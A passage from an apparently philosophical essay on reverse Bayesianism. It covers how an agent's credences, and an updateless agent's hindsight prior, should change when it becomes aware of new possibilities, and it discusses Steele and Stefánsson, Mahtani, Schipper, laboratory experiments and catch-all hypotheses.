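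The derivation requires the old hypotheses to be incompatible with the new one, but a film can be both French and a drama. Rigidity fixes how likely the film is to be French if it is a thriller or a comedy, but not if it is a drama, so the overall ratio of the probabilities of French and German could change even if the filmgoer satisfies rigidity. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the restricted models that its advocates use. In Karni and Vierø's model, for instance, an expansion only adds states that are incompatible with the old ones.

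Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, questions more generally why an agent should trust the ratios in its prior if the list of possibilities it was based on turns out to be incomplete. Schipper finds the rule more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for "transformative" ones, and builds a model in which a little doubt about the prior is enough to change the ratios.

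To adapt the model to the cinema, suppose the filmgoer is 90% confident in a prior that makes thriller and comedy equally likely and 10% confident in one that makes thriller twice as likely. The filmgoer acts on whichever prior seems most probable, which for now is the even one. When language difficulty comes up, each prior can be refined in many ways. The 90% might spread evenly over ten versions of the even prior, giving each 9%, while the 10% all goes to one version of the other. That version is now the most probable single prior, so the filmgoer's ratio of thriller to comedy changes from 1:1 to 2:1. This can happen however small the initial doubt, if the favored prior splits into enough versions.

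But the result depends on acting on the single most probable prior. A filmgoer who averaged the priors would give thriller a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after, and would keep the old ratio. So Schipper's example is more a reason to avoid relying on one prior when unsure which is right than a reason to abandon the ratios.

### Preference reversals

Keeping the ratios between hypotheses doesn't mean keeping one's ranking of actions. Suppose act 1 leads to a good outcome with credence 0.6 and a mediocre one with credence 0.4, and act 2 turns out well exactly when act 1 doesn't. If the good outcome has utility 1 and the mediocre one 0, act 1 is worth 0.6 and act 2 is worth 0.4. The agent then thinks of a terrible outcome, with utility −1, and gives credence 0.25 to a new state in which act 1 leads to it and act 2 turns out well. The old credences fall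 to 0.45 and 0.30, and the expected utilities become

act 1: 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.20

act 2: 0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55.

Karni and Vierø give an abstract version of this case. They add that discovering a new act can't reverse the agent's ranking of its existing acts, because the old states keep their probabilities and the existing acts' outcomes depend only on those states.

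Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original article, prove that when an agent discovers new consequences, the rule allows its choices among the available actions to reverse arbitrarily, even if an observer can work out exactly how the agent ranks the consequences. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses before and after such a discovery therefore can't detect a violation of the rule. They would need to see how the agent bets on the states.

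Schipper thinks this criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct their states, not to reverse Bayesianism. Schipper doesn't elaborate, but the point has some merit. In their construction any act might lead to the new consequence, so each discovery adds many new states on which the old acts can differ. Every reversal leaves the ratios between the old states intact. A different construction would not remove the problem entirely, because some reversals remain possible as long as the old acts can differ in some new state and the agent may give that state as much weight as it likes. So an updateless agent that keeps all its old ratios may still have to abandon the policy that was best by its old prior.

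### Laboratory experiments

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people follow the rule. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn that held 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked with a prize of 190. The participants did not know how many balls of each kind there were. They estimated the probability of each prize and could earn money for accuracy. The experimenters then brought out another urn, revealed that it contained a new prize, and emptied its 15 balls into the original urn. The participants then made new estimates.

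The new prize was low (15 tokens) for some participants and high (375) for others. The experimenters had told about half of the participants that the original urn contained "two and only two prizes" and had warned the others that new balls might be added, which made four groups. Adding the balls reduced the true shares of the old prizes from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, and participants lowered their estimates by roughly 0.1 on average.

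The probability ratio between the two old prizes did not change significantly in three of the four groups. It changed significantly among those who had received the warning and then saw the high prize, but by less than 0.01 on average, compared with a true ratio of 0.67. A Bayesian analysis favored constant ratios in all four groups.

These results are averages, however. Only 68 of the 343 participants in the comparison, about one in five, kept their ratio exactly constant. Most of the others changed it a little, some upward and some downward. In the group with the significant result, 61 people changed it in one direction and 29 in the other.

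The second experiment, at the University of Warwick, had 174 participants instead of the planned 300 because of the pandemic. Each participant drew marbles 30 times from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colors were inside. After every draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each color seen so far and how many were of colors not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios just before and just after a new color appeared. They found no significant change in any of their nine tests after correcting for multiple testing, though the estimates were less precise than in the first experiment.

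Participants kept a ratio exactly constant in about 43% of the comparisons. In nearly two thirds of those cases, they left all their estimates for the old colors unchanged, perhaps because the software had a button for re-entering the previous answer. They could still give the new color a positive estimate by taking its share from the marbles they had set aside for unseen colors.

The urn in the first experiment is close to an ideal case for the rule. Participants could see that balls had gone in and none had come out, so the true ratio could not have changed. The experiment is good evidence that people roughly follow the rule when it is plainly correct, which is notable because they often violate ordinary Bayesian updating. It doesn't show whether the rule is correct when a discovery might cast doubt on the old model. The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*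 (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), examines a case closer to that. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one.

Other experiments have tested the axiom of invariant risk preferences, which Schipper calls the main assumption behind reverse Bayesianism. Ma and Schipper (2017) tested whether people's attitudes to risk changed when they became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, and could not reject the hypothesis that those attitudes stayed the same. Schipper also cites Araujo and Piermont (2023) as a test of the axiom.

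Stable risk preferences are weak evidence for the rule, though, because someone can have the same attitude to risk as before and still change their mind about how likely thrillers are compared with comedies. Karni and colleagues report that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that the axiom of stable risk preferences follows from the other axioms in the original theorem on new consequences. If people had failed the test, at least one of those other axioms would have been wrong as well.

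### The weight of the newcomer

The filmgoer's 0.25 for drama did not come from the rule. A credence of 0.01 would have left thriller and comedy with 0.594 and 0.396, and a credence of 0.9 would have left them with 0.06 and 0.04. Both keep the ratio at 3 to 2. (Later work by Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum adds a further assumption, act independence, to pin the new credences down.)

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, but they argue that this isn't a serious limitation because ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply a prior either. In Savage's theory the prior comes from the agent's preferences between bets, and the probability of a new event can come from the agent's preferences in the same way once the agent has thought of the event. This reply is fair if the aim is to describe an agent who already has such preferences, but an agent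 building a hindsight prior is still trying to work out what its preferences should be.

In the No-mega case, for example, if an agent gives credence p to meeting No-mega, the rule requires it to give heads and tails (1 − p)/2 each. The rule doesn't determine p, and whether the agent should pay Omega depends on p.

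## Cases in which the old ratios should change

When an agent first thinks of No-mega, it seems right to keep heads and tails equally likely, because No-mega has no bearing on how a coin lands. But if thinking of a new proposition gives the agent a reason to favor one old hypothesis, A, over another, B, the ratio between their probabilities should change, just as it would if the agent had found evidence for A. Steele and Stefánsson give three examples of this and conclude that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality.

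### Special relativity

Before Einstein, physicists had never thought of special relativity, but they could wonder whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. According to special relativity, it doesn't. Once physicists learned of the theory and accepted it, they became far more confident that everyone would measure the same speed.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a physicist who knows only Newton's theory gives credence 0.9 to the measured speed varying and 0.1 to its being constant. The physicist then thinks of special relativity and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for Newton's theory, and within that 0.8 the physicist can keep the old ratio of 9 to 1:

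varies: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

constant: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.28.

The overall ratio has dropped from 9:1 to about 2.6:1, because all of the credence in the new theory went to one side.

Steele and Stefánsson's story mixes the effect of becoming aware of relativity with the effect of evidence for it, since physicists also had such evidence by the time they accepted the theory. A hindsight prior for a physicist in 1850 should leave out any evidence that came later. But the calculation above uses no evidence. Giving relativity any credence changes the ratio, and the size of the change depends on how much credence it gets. With 0.05 instead of 0.2, the new ratio would be about 5.9:1. So the physicist can't settle the old ratios first and choose a weight for the new theory afterwards.

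A defender of the rule might reply that "the speed is constant" is no longer the same proposition. On this view, the old hypothesis was that the speed is constant in a Newtonian world, and the discovery added a separate hypothesis that it is constant in a relativistic world. The ratio between the old hypotheses is then 0.72 to 0.08, still 9:1.

Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. They want to model the agent's own point of view, and the physicist sees the same question about light before and after. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, adds that if any growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions with new ones, the rule would have no content. The dispute makes little difference to the hindsight prior, though, because both sides end up with 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, and an agent betting on a constant speed has to add the last two together whatever it calls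 them.

### The surprise party

In a story from Steele and Stefánsson (the name Sam is added here), Sam's partner says she has to work late. That evening, Sam sees her go into the house of Sam's best friend and becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for Sam's birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to Sam. Sam now finds an affair less likely than before, relative to the possibility that the two are just warm friends.

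Sam's current credences should clearly change. It is less clear what should happen to Sam's hindsight prior if time 0 came before the sighting. Suppose that back then Sam gave an affair 0.05 and warm friendship 0.95, and would have put the probability of seeing a secret visit at 0.2 if there was an affair and 0.001 if there wasn't. Having seen the visit, Sam compares

affair: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

friendship: 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095,

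which makes an affair about 91% likely. But a party would give warm friends a reason to meet in secret. If that raises the 0.001 to 0.02, friendship gets 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and an affair is only about 34% likely.

The ratio of affair to friendship before the sighting is 1 to 19 in both calculations. Sam misjudged how likely friends are to visit each other secretly. So a hindsight prior can keep the old ratio between two hypotheses and still need new likelihoods. The new likelihoods matter to an updateless agent because the value of a policy such as "confront them after a secret visit" depends on the probabilities of an affair with a visit and of a friendship with a visit. Correcting Sam's mistake changes the ratio between those two probabilities from about 10:1 to about 1:2.

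### The simple-minded cinema owner

Refinements can change the ratios too, as when the filmgoer thinks of how difficult a film's language is. The filmgoer knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and so expects a film in easy language. Since the filmgoer also associates easy language with thrillers, they become more confident that the film is a thriller.

Suppose the filmgoer thinks that 80% of the easy films and 40% of the difficult ones are thrillers. If easy and difficult films were equally likely, the credence in a thriller would be 0.6, as before. But with this owner, the filmgoer gives an easy film 0.9, so

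thriller: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

comedy: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The ratio has risen from 3:2 to more than 3:1. Unlike the physicist, the filmgoer does not have to add a new kind of possibility. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the probability of a thriller at 0.6.

One objection is that the filmgoer is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since someone who knew that the owner was simple-minded should have expected a simple film all along. Steele and Stefánsson partly agree, but they point out that the filmgoer had not thought of language as one way a film can be simple. Becoming aware of it supplied a step that the inference needed. In their book they add, crediting the philosopher Alan Hájek, that if the old credences were flawed, it is hard to see why the agent should have to preserve their ratios.

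This objection is even weaker against changing a hindsight prior. A hindsight prior follows the agent's current standards, so it should correct any sloppy reasoning behind the old prior.

Another defense of the rule divides the episode into two steps. The filmgoer first becomes aware of language difficulty and keeps thriller at 0.6, then learns something that raises it to 0.76. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal theory along these lines, in which an agent may keep its old ratios as its awareness grows but also conditionalize on new information before anyone can find out what it believes. Anyone who compares its credences before and after will then see the ratios change.

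The filmgoer could first treat easy and difficult as equally likely, then raise the probability of easy to 0.9 by Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. The arithmetic works, but nothing happened between the two steps. The filmgoer already knew about the owner, so an even split was never reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning whose only purpose is to save the rule that old ratios stay the same.

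As with the athlete's painkiller, separating the steps is useful for a hindsight prior when the agent did learn something later. The figure of 0.6 may be right after all if the filmgoer found out about the owner only after time 0.

### Restricting the rule

Steele and Stefánsson explain these cases by how a new proposition changes the agent's understanding of the old ones. In their model, adding a basic proposition changes every possibility, so "thriller" now covers a different set of them. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the credences that growing awareness affects and those it doesn't. Halpern and Piermont (2020) make a similar point in *Dynamic Awareness*. A mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time, without learning whether it is true, might still change methods of proof and revise beliefs about what is true.

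One might hope to keep the ratios at least where the new proposition makes no difference. In an early draft, Steele and Stefánsson proposed applying the rule only when the growth in awareness is "evidentially irrelevant" to the comparison of A with B. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the new basic propositions is true. Growth is evidentially irrelevant for A versus B if either of these conditions holds:

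- A and B are both incompatible with N, so that P+(A | N) = P+(B | N) = 0.
- The ratio given N equals the old ratio, so that P+(A | N) / P+(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

Thriller and comedy satisfy the first condition when the filmgoer thinks of drama, since a drama is neither. French and German might satisfy the second. If they were equally likely before and dramas are as likely to be French as German, they should stay equally likely. But if the filmgoer thinks that 80% of dramas are French and gives drama a probability of 0.25, the probability of French rises from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575. The two answers about the speed of light satisfy neither condition, because given special relativity, one has probability 1 and the other probability 0.

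### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani found two cases that this restriction doesn't handle. In The Other Tenant, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and gives credence 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then the guest realizes that the flat might have another tenant.

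In The Other Tails, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. The agent believes the tails side always shows a lion, so it assigns 0.5 each to heads, tails and "lion". The agent then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side.

The unrestricted rule gives the new possibility a probability of 0 in both cases. In the flat case, landlord and tenant are incompatible and cover every possibility, so keeping their ratio fixes both at 0.5. Keeping the ratio of landlord to Bob then fixes Bob at 0.5 as well, and the other tenant gets 0. The same reasoning gives Stonehenge 0.

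The agent therefore has to give up one of the ratios. Suppose the new possibility should get 0.2.

| | Keep landlord to Bob, or heads to lion | Keep landlord to tenant, or heads to tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.3, other tenant 0.2 |
| **Coin** | heads 0.4, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the flat example, Mahtani favors the credences on the left. There may be two tenants instead of one, so it is natural to become more confident that the singer is a tenant, and the guest has no reason to start favoring the landlord over Bob. In the coin example, the credences on the right are clearly correct, because a different picture on the tails side doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails.

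The restricted rule gives the right answer in the flat example but not in the coin example. Heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the growth in awareness counts as irrelevant to comparing them, and the rule keeps their probabilities equal. The rule doesn't apply to heads and tails, because a coin showing Stonehenge must have landed tails. As a result, the probability of heads wrongly drops to 0.4.

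That could make an updateless agent abandon a good policy. Suppose Omega tosses this coin and asks for $100 on tails, but on heads pays only $120 to an agent that would have paid on tails. If the probability of heads is 0.5, paying is worth 0.5 × $120 − 0.5 × $100 = $10. If it is 0.4, paying is worth 0.4 × $120 − 0.6 × $100 = −$12, so the agent would stop paying because it had heard about a different engraving.

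Mahtani argues that no formal restriction could give the right answer in both cases. The two cases have the same old credences and the same logical relations between propositions. Replacing "landlord" with "heads", "tenant" with "tails", "Bob" with "lion" and "other tenant" with "Stonehenge" turns one case into the other. A rule that depends only on the credences and logical relations must therefore give the same answer in both.

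The coin and flat cases differ in why the agent had its credences. In the coin case, the agent gave tails 0.5 because the coin was fair, and gave lion 0.5 only because lion seemed to be the same thing as tails. In the flat case, the guest started from two people who might be singing, and gave "tenant" 0.5 only because Bob was a tenant. If the guest had known that the landlord sings in the shower on exactly half of all mornings when someone sings there, the credence in "landlord" should have stayed at 0.5, as in the coin case. An agent rebuilding its prior therefore needs to remember its old credences and its reasons for them.

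### What remains of the rule

In response to Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson added a second requirement to their restricted rule. The rigidity condition from which philosophers had derived reverse Bayesianism must hold for the two hypotheses in question. With D again standing for the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true, in an expansion

P+(A) = P+(A | D) × P+(D) + P+(A | N) × P+(N),

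and likewise for B. Rigidity makes the first term proportional to P(A). Evidential irrelevance makes the second term either zero for both hypotheses or proportional to P(A) as well. Either way, the ratio of A to B stays the same.

The new requirement rules out the wrong answer about the coin. Given that the coin shows heads or a lion, the correct credence in heads is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, not the old 0.5, so the restricted rule no longer applies. But an agent must already know what its new credences should be to tell that the rule doesn't apply. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the restricted rule is not a substantive requirement, since its conclusion follows logically from its conditions. The rule describes cases in which the ratios stay the same, and an agent can't use it to work out a hindsight prior.

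They doubt that there is any general rule of conservative belief change for growing awareness. They leave open whether the rigidity condition might hold for expansions. It held when special relativity was discovered, since the ratio within Newton's theory stayed at 9:1, but they reject it for refinements. The cinema owner is a counterexample, and so is Mahtani's coin, which they count as a partial refinement because only tails splits in two.

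Romanovskiy (2022), in the University of Amsterdam master's thesis *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, is less pessimistic, adding two similar counterexamples to the rule but arguing that it can still serve as part of a general procedure for revising credences. An agent rebuilding its prior could reasonably start from the old ratios, the conservative choice, and then ask whether the new hypothesis gives it a reason to change them.

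Roussos defends the rule differently, by separating awareness growth into two stages. In the first, which Roussos calls awareness revision, the agent works out how the propositions in its new awareness state correspond to those in its old one. In the second, belief extension, it assigns credences. Roussos reformulates reverse Bayesianism to use the correspondence from the first stage, which allows it to handle cases like Mahtani's.

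If the guest matches the old possibility "a tenant, namely Bob, is singing" with the new possibility "Bob is singing", the rule keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely. If the agent with the coin matches the old possibility "tails, with a lion" with the new, broader possibility "tails", the rule keeps heads and tails equally likely. This doesn't contradict Mahtani's point about formal restrictions, because the rule now also needs the matching as an input, which the agent has to supply.

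Roussos's model doesn't settle which matches an agent should make. Roussos suggests making them conservatively, so that the agent keeps any earlier reasoning about the structure of its possibilities that the discovery doesn't affect. This works well for the coin, because a new engraving doesn't affect the reasoning that a fair coin has two equally likely sides. But Roussos calls the proposal partial and spells it out only for a special case. It also requires more of the two-step reply than the filmgoer's case did. Mahtani notes that in the flat, a first step that obeyed the unrestricted rule would give the other tenant probability zero, which conditionalization could never raise.

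### Attitudes to what one has not considered

Mahtani draws a more radical conclusion from the two cases. If the old conscious credences don't determine the new ones, something else about the agent must, and Mahtani thinks it is the agent's existing attitude to the possibility it hadn't consciously considered. Bradley holds that people can have attitudes only to propositions they are aware of. Mahtani replies that people often have beliefs they aren't thinking about or can't bring to mind. For instance, someone may know the answer to a quiz question but recognize it only when someone else says it. Such attitudes are dispositional, meaning they show up in how the person would react under the right conditions.

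The main argument for this is about surprise. Suppose the guest runs the kitchen tap, which disrupts the shower, and the singer shouts at the landlord to sort out the water for "Bob and I". The guest learns all at once that there is another tenant. On a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, the guest would be only mildly surprised. But an old friend who had often stayed in this small flat and had never heard of anyone else living there would be astonished. In neither case had the guest thought of another tenant. Mahtani argues that we can explain the different reactions only if the guest's attitude to the possibility already differed between the two cases.

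These attitudes might be credences. Mahtani considers measuring credences by the bets someone would accept if offered them. On that measure, the guest could have had a credence in another tenant all along, and many supposed examples of unawareness would not involve missing credences. Ordinary conditionalization could also explain some of the changes. If something in the singer's voice makes the guest think of another tenant, it may also be evidence that a tenant is singing. But seeing a coin with Stonehenge on it isn't evidence that the next toss will land tails.

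Often, though, a possibility occurs to someone without any new evidence. Mahtani doesn't have a rule for this and regards it as part of a wider problem for Bayesians. A philosopher may think about three propositions for a long time and then notice how they are related. This can change the philosopher's credences without any new evidence or proposition.

The argument from surprise is not conclusive. The old friend consciously believes that Bob and the landlord share all their news, and could work out on the spot that a secret tenant would be very odd. On this explanation, the different reactions come from different beliefs about the flat and the people in it, and the guest needs no stored attitude toward the tenant. On both explanations, though, the answer depends on what the guest believed before the singer shouted, beyond the two credences of 0.5.

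On Mahtani's view, the question of what prior an agent would have held can have a definite answer, because the agent had a disposition at time 0 even if it had no conscious credence. An old friend rebuilding a prior from before the shout should assign a lower probability to there being another tenant than a first-time visitor should, and remembering how surprised they were would help them estimate how much lower. But surprise is only a guide, because the agent still has to judge whether its dispositions were reasonable. Alice's fear after witnessing a crash would also have been a disposition, and she should ignore it when constructing her hindsight prior.

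Dispositions are more helpful when an agent has overlooked a possibility than when the idea is completely new to them. Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts, childhood learning and experiences that transform a person. A guest who forgot to consider a second tenant already understood what tenants are. It is much less plausible that a physicist in 1850 had some attitude to special relativity that could be recovered.

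### Doubting the whole prior

So far, each change of ratio has had a reason, such as what relativity implies about light or what the owner's taste implies about genre. In Schipper's model of an agent with slight doubts about its prior, a ratio can change even when the new proposition is irrelevant to the old ones. The filmgoer who was 90% confident in an even prior acted on whichever single prior was most probable, and so switched to the rival prior when the even one split into ten versions.

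The model is more general than that example. The agent has credences about which prior is right, called second-order beliefs. It gives 1 − 1/n to a prior on which thriller and comedy are equally likely, and 1/n to one on which thriller is twice as likely, where n is a whole number greater than 2. When language difficulty comes up, the even prior can become any of n versions. For k from 1 to n, version k divides each genre's one half as follows:

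easy: 1/2 − 1/(2k)

difficult: 1/(2k).

With k = 2, easy and difficult are equally likely. With k = 10, easy films get 0.45 in each genre and difficult ones get 0.05. Every version keeps thriller and comedy equal, so every version obeys reverse Bayesianism. The rival prior has only one version. It could, for example, give 3/6 to an easy thriller and 1/6 to each of the other three possibilities, which keeps thriller twice as likely as comedy. (The numbers printed for this step in Schipper's preliminary note make thriller three times as likely, but the argument doesn't depend on them.)

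If the versions of the even prior share its weight equally, each gets

(1 − 1/n) / n = 1/n − 1/n²,

which is always less than the 1/n that goes to the rival's single version. With n = 10, this is the filmgoer's 9/100 against 1/10. With n = 1,000, the agent starts out 99.9% confident in the even prior and still abandons it, by 0.000999 to 0.001.

The agent's second-order beliefs obey reverse Bayesianism throughout, since the versions of the even prior still have a combined weight of 1 − 1/n. But the agent will seem to have broken the rule to an observer who sees only the prior it acts on. Schipper based the model on work by the economist Ortoleva, whose agents reconsider their prior when something happens to which they had given a very low probability. In Schipper's version, a new idea is enough to make the agent reconsider. Schipper thinks the model may suit ideas that transform how a person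 sees the world.

The agent could avoid the switch by averaging the priors, or by counting the versions of the even prior together, since they still outweigh the rival by nine to one when n is 10. The switch therefore depends on how finely the agent divides each prior. The rule allows it to draw ten distinctions within the prior it trusts and none within the one it doubts. An open-minded updateless agent that rebuilt its prior this way could abandon a good policy because it had thought about its favorite prior in more detail.

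## How much probability to give the new hypothesis

An agent with good reason to keep the ratios between its old hypotheses still has to decide how much credence to move from them to the new one. Alice has no old ratios to keep, so this is her only problem. She should swerve when the predictor dares only if p(C), her prior probability for the crazy type, is above 1/10. Several methods can give her a value for p(C), but most can put it on either side of 1/10, depending on inputs she has to supply herself.

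### Holding some credence in reserve

One method is for the agent to reserve part of its credence in advance for a catch-all hypothesis ("none of the above"). When a new hypothesis comes up, the agent takes credence for it from this reserve. The old hypotheses keep exactly the credences they had, so their ratios also stay the same. Romanovskiy traces this procedure, called "shaving off", to the philosopher John Earman.

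Suppose Alice starts the game with 0.95 on the normal predictor and 0.05 on the catch-all. When she thinks of the crazy type, she can give it at most 0.05. Even if everything in the catch-all leads to a crash, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. No argument about how common crazy drivers are could change her decision, because she fixed that limit when she chose the size of the catch-all. If she had put 0.3 on the catch-all instead, p(C) could be anything up to 0.3, and shaving off wouldn't determine which value to use.

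An open-minded Alice doesn't have to accept the cap. Her hindsight prior follows her present standards, and if she now thinks the crazy type deserved 0.2, she must also think that a reserve of 0.05 was too small. But then the reserve doesn't determine p(C). It is more useful earlier, when it might make her hesitate to commit to always daring.

Even for that, Alice would need to know more than its size. To work out what a policy is worth, she has to know how each type of predictor responds to it, and she can't say how a type she hasn't thought of would respond. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages over a list of theories to judge how likely various systems are to be conscious, leaves out an "Unknown Theory X" because the modelers knew neither what prior to give it nor what it would predict. They chose to add new theories as they come up and redistribute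 the credences then, which puts them in Alice's position.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), which concerns a proposed extension of particle physics, does assign a prior to the possibility that the true explanation of the evidence is one nobody has conceived of. By default, an agent in the model sets this prior equal to that of a new hypothesis with nothing to support it, and a pessimistic agent doubles it. If Alice's default for unknown dangers were 0.06, the same pessimism would raise it to 0.12, which is enough to make her swerve if she assigned all of it to the crazy type.

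Romanovskiy discusses two objections that Earman himself raised to shaving off. The first is that the reserve shrinks each time, so later hypotheses get less probability however plausible they are. If Alice begins with a reserve of 0.3 and gives half of what is left to each new hypothesis, the first gets 0.15, the second 0.075 and the third 0.0375. Only the first could make her swerve. The second objection is that scientific revolutions change scientists' credences in the old theories, whereas shaving off leaves those credences unchanged.

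Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both problems by giving the catch-all no definite prior. Romanovskiy prefers this version and argues that people sometimes can't even call a catch-all likely or unlikely. But an indefinite prior doesn't help Alice, who needs to know whether her probability is above or below 1/10.

The philosopher Patrick Maher tried to give the reserve some structure. He proposed that the agent has credences in theories nobody has formulated yet, which it identifies by the order in which they will appear, as the next theory, the one after that, and so on. It also has credences about how well each will score on a measure of theoretical virtue, which might combine simplicity, scope and accuracy. Alice could then decide in advance how much credence the next theory of predictors would deserve if it scored well. If she then thought of the crazy type and it did score well, she would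 give it that credence.

This is the most informative kind of catch-all, but it depends on the scoring. Lists of virtues differ. Thomas Kuhn's consists of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, while Larry Laudan's includes surprising correct predictions and tests against diverse phenomena. Even a single virtue can be ambiguous. Romanovskiy points out that scientists could measure a polynomial's simplicity by the number of its unknown terms or by its highest power. x⁹ is simpler than x² + x + 1 by the first measure but more complex by the second.

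### Whether the catch-all makes sense

Steele and Stefánsson's more basic objection is that the agent may not be able to understand "none of the above." The phrase means every possibility in some larger set except the ones the agent has listed. To understand it, the agent would seem to need a grasp of the larger set, but by assumption it can't articulate some of that set's members. They also object that schemes like Maher's, which specify in advance what form new ideas will take, limit what the agent can later become aware of.

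They concede that the first point may prove too much, since people have credences in many propositions whose meaning they couldn't spell out precisely. Their model allows an agent to have a catch-all, but they reject the stronger claim that rationality requires one.

De Canson defends something close to the stronger claim in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and has thought of only two genres, novels and poems. By the standard rules, an agent that has a credence in "novel or poems" must also have one in its negation, "neither a novel nor poems". This catch-all is no more mysterious than the negation "it will not rain".

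De Canson rejects the usual complaint that nobody could have grounds for giving a catch-all any particular credence, arguing that people can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to list what falls under it. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book is probably something less ordinary than a novel or a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories turned out to be false may reasonably expect the true theory to be one that nobody has formulated. Conversely, someone can understand "novel" and "poems" well and have no idea which is likelier.

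De Canson also doubts that a catch-all is always harder to understand than its rivals. Someone with no physics training who hears of the candidate theories supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "some other theory".

On de Canson's view, all awareness growth is refinement. When the recipient thinks of short stories, the catch-all "neither a novel nor poems" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". The recipient had always counted these possibilities together and can now tell them apart. Steele and Stefánsson call this picture more elegant than their own, which needs both refinement and expansion, but they are not convinced that rational agents must always entertain a catch-all.

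The examples suggest what Alice might base her reserve on. If she knew that the organizers of the game liked to invite eccentrics, she would have had reason to make it large, even before she could describe one. Steele and Stefánsson report that the economists Grant and Quiggin base the catch-all's probability on how often the agent has overlooked things in the past. If 3 of Alice's last 20 opponents had behaved in a way she hadn't thought of, she might have reserved 0.15.

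But the refinement view doesn't determine how the reserve should split. De Canson treats what credences an agent should have after its awareness grows as a separate question. The view also fits some versions of Alice's story better than others. In the original, she gives probability 1 to the normal predictor, so "not normal" has probability 0, and so does every hypothesis split from it. De Canson regards an agent who wrongly takes its list to be complete as an instance of a familiar problem, which is that the standard theory assumes agents see all logical relations. This may explain what went wrong with Alice's prior, but she still needs a new one.

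### Predicting unseen kinds

A biologist collecting insects might ask how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet found in the collection. Statisticians have studied this question, called the sampling of species problem, since long before economists took up unawareness. Zabell (1992) connects it to a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, and notes that a modern theory of how random samples divide into kinds leads to the same rule.

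Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, explains how an agent can have such credences without being able to conceive of the kinds themselves. It labels each kind by when it first appears. Before catching anything, the biologist can consider the possibility that the third insect will be of the same kind as the first and the second will be of a different kind. An agent that has made T draws and found k kinds can then use these formulas:

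chance that the next draw is a new kind = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

chance that it is known kind j = (n_j − α) / (T + θ).

Here n_j is the number of times kind j has come up, and α and θ describe the agent's attitude to novelty, with 0 ≤ α < 1 and θ > −α. Schipper pictures an urn in the agent's mind that at first holds only a black ball of weight θ, representing novelty. When the agent draws a colored ball, it returns the ball with another of the same color. When it draws the black ball, it returns that ball with a ball of a new color, of weight 1 − α, and adds α to the black ball's weight. The larger α is, the more each surprise raises the agent's expectation of further surprises. De Morgan's rule is the case α = 0 and θ = 1, in which the chance of a new kind is 1/(T + 1).

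Suppose Alice had seen T drivers before the game and all of them were normal. With α = 0, her credence that the next driver would be of a new kind is

| Drivers seen | θ = 1 (De Morgan) | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If she assumes that any new kind of driver would be crazy, then under De Morgan's rule she should swerve if she has seen fewer than nine drivers and dare if she has seen more than nine. With θ = 3, she should still swerve after seeing 20. When α is positive, the chance of a new kind also depends on how many kinds she has seen. With α = 0.5, θ = 1 and 20 drivers, that chance is 0.07 if all the drivers were of one kind and 0.14 if they were of four kinds.

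Schipper shows how to infer α and θ from an agent's choices. Suppose α = 0 and a risk-neutral agent is offered a bet that pays $1 if the second draw differs in kind from the first. If the agent values the bet at 50 cents, θ is 1, and if it values the bet at 75 cents, θ is 3. This helps an observer who wants to know what the agent believes. But Alice wants to know what she should have believed, and to get p(C) from the formulas she would first have to decide what θ should be.

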